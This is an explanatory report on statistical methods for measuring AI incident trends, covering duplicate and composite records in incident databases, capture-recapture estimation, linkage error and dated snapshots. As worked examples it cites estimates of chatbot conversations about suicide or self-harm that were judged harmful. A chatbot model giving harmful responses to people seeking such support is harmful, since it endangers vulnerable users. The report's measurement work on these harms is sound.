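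### One kind of harm, five growth rates

Mengesha and colleagues developed a framework for deciding whether a harm is getting worse. It separates the amount of harm from exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for that harm to occur. An analyst estimates both for two periods, then checks whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. For example, a harm is "escalating" if both are rising and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling.

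In their study of chatbots and self-harm, the growth from 2024 to 2025 depends enormously on what an analyst counts.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated harms in those AIID incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
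| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

Two of the three composite reports among the 12 AIID incidents for 2025 account for almost the entire jump in estimated harms.

The same thing happened with deepfake investment scams. The number of matching AIID incidents rose from 13 to 21, while the upper estimate of victims rose from 1,101 to 970,166. A single composite report can affect a total more than all the linkage errors in a dataset, so analysts should count composites separately before they check for duplicates.

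Mengesha and colleagues based their conclusion on estimates of chatbot use rather than on incident counts. They estimate that conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that were harmful fell from about 60% to 33%. They classify the trend as mitigating, giving that category a weight of 59%, escalating 10% and unclassifiable 32%. An analyst with only AIM's raw entries would have seen a nearly tenfold increase and might have concluded that chatbots were becoming much more dangerous.

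### Do stable errors cancel?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods. The arithmetic supports them:

growth in records = growth in events × growth in records per event

If each event produces 1.2 records in both years, a rise from 100 to 150 events appears as a rise from 120 to 180 records, which is also 50%. This argument requires the number of records per event to stay constant, and the paper states that it assumes a fixed way of measuring.

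Their own case suggests that this assumption can fail. AIM had 8 matching entries for one case in 2024 and 77 for three cases in 2025, so entries per case rose from 8 to about 26. At 8 entries per case, 77 entries would have represented about ten cases. This is weak evidence, because it depends on four cases and the extra entries include composites as well as duplicates. AIM also changed its method in November 2024, so unless the OECD reprocessed the earlier news, its counts for the two years weren't all produced the same way.

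An analyst can still calculate how much linkage errors would have to change to overturn a result. For driverless vehicles in the United States, Mengesha and colleagues report 537 incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 incidents per million miles. For duplicates to explain that fall, each crash in 2024 would need to have produced 1.7 times as many records as each crash in 2025. That is hard to believe, so the rate probably fell even allowing for linkage errors, though the mileage figures are also uncertain.

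Delays also mean that the most recent period is always incomplete. The program that Mengesha and colleagues use to search the databases can exclude the latest three months. AIID created its record of the Austin ambulance incident three and a half months after the event, so this buffer would have been slightly too short.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes nowcasting, which means estimating the usual delay and using it to reconstruct the number of events in each period. If 60% of a quarter's incidents normally reach the database within three months, 30 incidents so far suggest an eventual total of 50. False splits can inflate this estimate because they also tend to arrive late. If a quarter with 30 early records normally gains 20 real incidents and 15 false splits after the first three months, the estimated total will be 65 instead of 50. Editors therefore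 need to remove duplicates before anyone estimates the delay.

The same paper uses Google search data to separate changes in risk from surges in public attention. This adjustment could offset some of the splitting that heavy coverage causes. But if attention rises because harm has risen, it could also remove part of a real increase.

### When an overcount is still a lower bound

The claim by Mengesha and colleagues that even an inflated count is probably a lower bound on harm is correct as long as:

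share of events recorded × records per recorded event < 1

If each recorded event has an average of 1.6 records, the number of records is still lower than the true number of events whenever the database covers less than 62.5% of them. Coverage of harmful chatbot conversations is far below that threshold, with 77 entries for 4 million conversations.

The claim is weaker where reporting is nearly complete, as it may be for the driverless-vehicle crashes that US companies must report. If companies reported every qualifying crash and a tenth of the crashes had a second report, 1,021 reports would represent only 928 crashes.

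Treating an inflated count as a firm minimum can do more damage than publishing it. The framework discards any estimate of harm below the number a database has recorded. Suppose 100 events occurred, and an analyst correctly estimates 100 with a 95% range from 50 to 200. If a database has found 90 of those events but holds 120 records because of false splits, the framework would discard about 70% of the analyst's probability distribution, including the correct answer.

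Mengesha and colleagues note that the minimum rarely affects their results now, because recorded harm is usually far below estimated harm. It will matter more as coverage improves, and so will removing duplicates. Lower bounds also can't establish a trend. If there were at least 8 events in one year and at least 77 in the next, the true number may still not have risen.

### Estimating the events that no list contains

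Capture-recapture estimates the whole total, including events that no database recorded. Ecologists use it to count animals, and statistical offices use it to measure how many people a census missed. In its simplest form, it applies the overlap calculation already used for missed links to two incomplete lists with n1 and n2 events, of which m are on both:

estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one database has 400 incidents, another has 300, and 120 are in both. The estimated total is 1,000. The databases have 580 different incidents between them, so an estimated 420 are in neither.

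Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, set out the standard assumptions. The population must not change, each list must select events independently, and at least one list must be equally likely to include every event. Neither list may contain duplicates or items that don't belong, and the linkage must be perfect. Linkage errors affect the estimate as follows:

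| Linkage | Incidents in the lists | Shared | Different incidents counted | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 400 and 300 | 120 | 580 | 1,000 |
| A quarter of the links missed | 400 and 300 | 90 | 610 | 1,333 |
| 30 false links added | 400 and 300 | 150 | 550 | 800 |
| 60 unlinked duplicates in the second list | 400 and 360 | 120 | 640 | 1,200 |

Missing a quarter of the links raises the simple count of different incidents by only 5%, but it raises the capture-recapture estimate by 33%. A linkage system that is accurate enough for a search tool may therefore be far too inaccurate for capture-recapture.

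If the precision and recall of the links are known, an analyst can correct the overlap:

true overlap = links made × precision / recall

With 90 links, perfect precision and 75% recall, the corrected overlap is 120 and the estimate returns to 1,000. If the analyst wrongly assumed 85% recall, the estimate would be 1,133. *Naive linkage error corrected dual system estimation* (Račinskij, 2020) proposes a simple correction that makes the variance of the corrected estimate easy to calculate. The variance can help an analyst decide how many records to match again by hand to measure the linkage errors.

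Because checking links by hand takes a lot of work, Dasylva and colleagues estimate linkage errors from the number of links each record has. In the simplest model, a record has a correct link with probability p and a random number of false links, averaging λ. The mean number of links is p + λ and the variance is p(1 − p) + λ, so the mean minus the variance is p². If records have 0.95 links on average with a variance of 0.31, p is 0.8 and λ is 0.15.

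When the other list is complete, p is the recall. When it isn't, a record may lack a correct link because the program missed the match or because the event isn't on the other list. Dasylva and colleagues deal with this by linking loosely enough to find nearly all true matches, or by modelling how the fields depend on one another within true matches. Their method also allows error rates to differ between kinds of record. AI incident data would need this because a report about Waymo gets more false links than one about an obscure company.

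*Linkage Free Dual System Estimation* (2019) calculates the total directly from the parameters of the linkage model, without deciding which pairs are links. Nobody has to set a threshold or review uncertain pairs, but the result still depends on those parameters being right.

### Lists built from the same news

Even with perfect links, capture-recapture would be unreliable for AI incident databases because they draw on much of the same news. Suppose half of 1,000 events get wide coverage. One database includes 70% of these and 10% of the others, for a total of 400. Another includes 55% and 5%, for a total of 300. The expected overlap is 195 events, compared with 120 if inclusion in the two databases were independent, so the estimate is 615 events instead of 1,000.

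This happens even if neither database copies from the other, because both tend to include the famous events. Copying makes it worse, and some of AIID's incidents came from AIAAIC. In the example, missing about 38% of the links would bring the estimate back to 1,000 by accident, so a plausible result is not evidence that the method worked.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture against a known total. AI agents carried out office and computing tasks while three logs recorded their actions and a separate ledger held the true total. Theodoro then deleted log entries at random and checked whether the method's 95% intervals contained the true total.

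| How Theodoro matched the log entries | Office tasks | Computing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| By an exact identifier | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| By what the entry said the action did | 89.3% | 40.1% |

Matching by description linked different actions that had the same effect. AI incident databases have a similar problem, because they have no common identifier and two robot crashes can have nearly identical descriptions. Duplicates were even more damaging. When Theodoro duplicated one entry in twenty in all three logs, the intervals contained the true number only 9.4% of the time.

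The intervals also failed when the logs lost some types of action more often than others. When the logs lost 20% more of the actions that one of them could never detect, the intervals contained the true value only 18.7% of the time. They were barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have spotted the problem from the output. The experiment used log entries, not news, so its percentages don't carry over to incident databases.

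Two lists from different channels, such as a regulator's crash reports and a news-based database, would be closer to independent than two news-based databases. They would still be dependent if journalists learned of crashes from the regulator.

### False and hidden signals in drug safety

Drug regulators look for signals, which are combinations of a drug and a reaction that appear in reports more often than expected. Kiguba and colleagues cite a study of quinine and thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the cells that help blood clot. Of 141 reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database from 1974 to 2000, 28 were duplicates, so the raw count was 25% too high. The study found that the duplicates had exaggerated the signal. For clozapine and inflammation of the heart muscle, 287 of 3,572 reports in VigiBase were duplicates, so that count was about 9% too high.

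An excess of 25% matters most when the count is near a regulator's threshold for acting. Suppose a regulator investigates any combination with at least twice the expected number of reports, and it expects 60 for quinine. The 141 raw reports would trigger an investigation because they are 2.35 times the expected number, but the 113 distinct cases would not, at 1.88 times.

Duplicates can also hide a signal by raising the background rate. Suppose a reaction appears in 20 of 1,000 reports about one drug (2%) and in 1,000 of 100,000 reports about all other drugs (1%), a ratio of 2. If 400 duplicates of a famous case of the same reaction to another drug enter the database, the background rate rises to 1.4% and the ratio falls to about 1.4.

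Duplicate entries could hide a problem in an AI incident database in the same way. If one company's famous failure had dozens of entries, another company's unusually high number of similar failures would look more ordinary. False merges would also hide the problem, by combining the second company's separate failures.

### Showing the uncertainty in a count

An analyst can count incidents under both a strict and a loose linking threshold. Suppose the strict threshold, which links only the most certain pairs, gives 450 incidents one year and 540 the next, while the loose threshold gives 400 and 410. The increase is 20% under the strict threshold and 2.5% under the loose one, so the data support only a vague claim that incidents increased. The true increase could still lie outside this range, because neither threshold can link reports that the search never paired.

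Allmendinger and colleagues also tried several matching rules when they compared incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors. For 50% of the 1,901 incidents, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. The share fell to 42% with broader risk categories and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. The main result therefore depends partly on the matching rule.

That share is less sensitive to duplicates than a total. If 95 of the 950 undisclosed incidents were duplicates and none of the others were, the share would fall only from 50% to 47%.

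A more precise approach uses the match probabilities directly instead of turning each one into a yes or no. Suppose a database has 1,000 records, including 200 separate pairs that each have a 60% chance of being duplicates. A program that links every pair above 50% would report 800 incidents. The expected number of duplicates is 120, so the best estimate is 880 incidents. If the probabilities are accurate and the pairs are independent, the true number is very likely between 866 and 894, far above the program's count.

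Adding up probabilities works when no record belongs to more than one possible pair. Larger groups of possibly matching records need a different method. *Bayesian Propagation of Record Linkage Uncertainty into Population Size Estimation* (Sadinle, 2018) applies one such method to lists of civilians killed in El Salvador's civil war, which had duplicates, misspellings and missing dates. In one illustration, a list has three records for a Pedro Garcia killed on different dates in 1980. A record on another list gives only the year, so it could match any of the three.

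Sadinle's method, called linkage averaging, has three steps:

1. A linkage model produces many plausible groupings of all the records, with likelier groupings appearing more often.
2. The analyst makes a separate capture-recapture estimate from each grouping.
3. The analyst averages the results, including their uncertainty.

In a simplified version, suppose the lists contain 400 and 300 incidents, and three equally likely groupings give overlaps of 110, 120 and 130. The estimated totals are then 1,091, 1,000 and 923, which average 1,005. An analyst who treated the middle grouping as certain would report a standard deviation of about 59. Including the differences between the groupings raises it to about 91.

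One team can do the linking and pass only the groupings to another team, which never needs the names or other details. Government offices with confidential incident files could use this arrangement. The method can't correct a linkage model that is wrong in every grouping, and it doesn't make dependent lists independent.

### Dated snapshots

Past totals change as editors revise entries. If an editor merges two entries for the same company, one with 20 incidents and the other with 8 different ones, the company's count rises to 28 although no new incidents have occurred. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date of the data they use. Researchers who use AIM also need to save their own exports.

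Saved copies of a database also allow a rough check for changes in how it groups reports. If AIID had begun to split incidents more often, the number of reports per incident should have fallen.

| Source of the figures | Date of the data | Incidents | Reports | Reports per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (hazards removed) | October 2024 | 815 | 3,805 | 4.7 |
| *From Incidents to Insights* | March 2025 | 962 | 4,743 | 4.9 |
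| *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* | October 2025 | 1,200 | 5,300 | 4.4 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | By mid-2026 | 1,405 | 6,787 | 4.8 |

There is no lasting decline, which is mildly reassuring. The check could miss a change if splitting and press coverage had increased together.

Comparing years within a single up-to-date copy can be unfair, because editors have had longer to work on the older years. Suppose a copy from January 2025 has 200 incidents for 2024. Over the next year, editors merge 10 duplicates and add 45 incidents that they had missed, so the January 2026 copy has 235 for 2024. It also has 210 for 2025. Within that copy, incidents appear to fall by 11% from 2024 to 2025. If each year is instead counted as it stood the following January, they appear to rise by 5%, from 200 to 210. The second comparison is fairer if editors worked at about the same pace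 in both years, but it is possible only if somebody kept the earlier copy.
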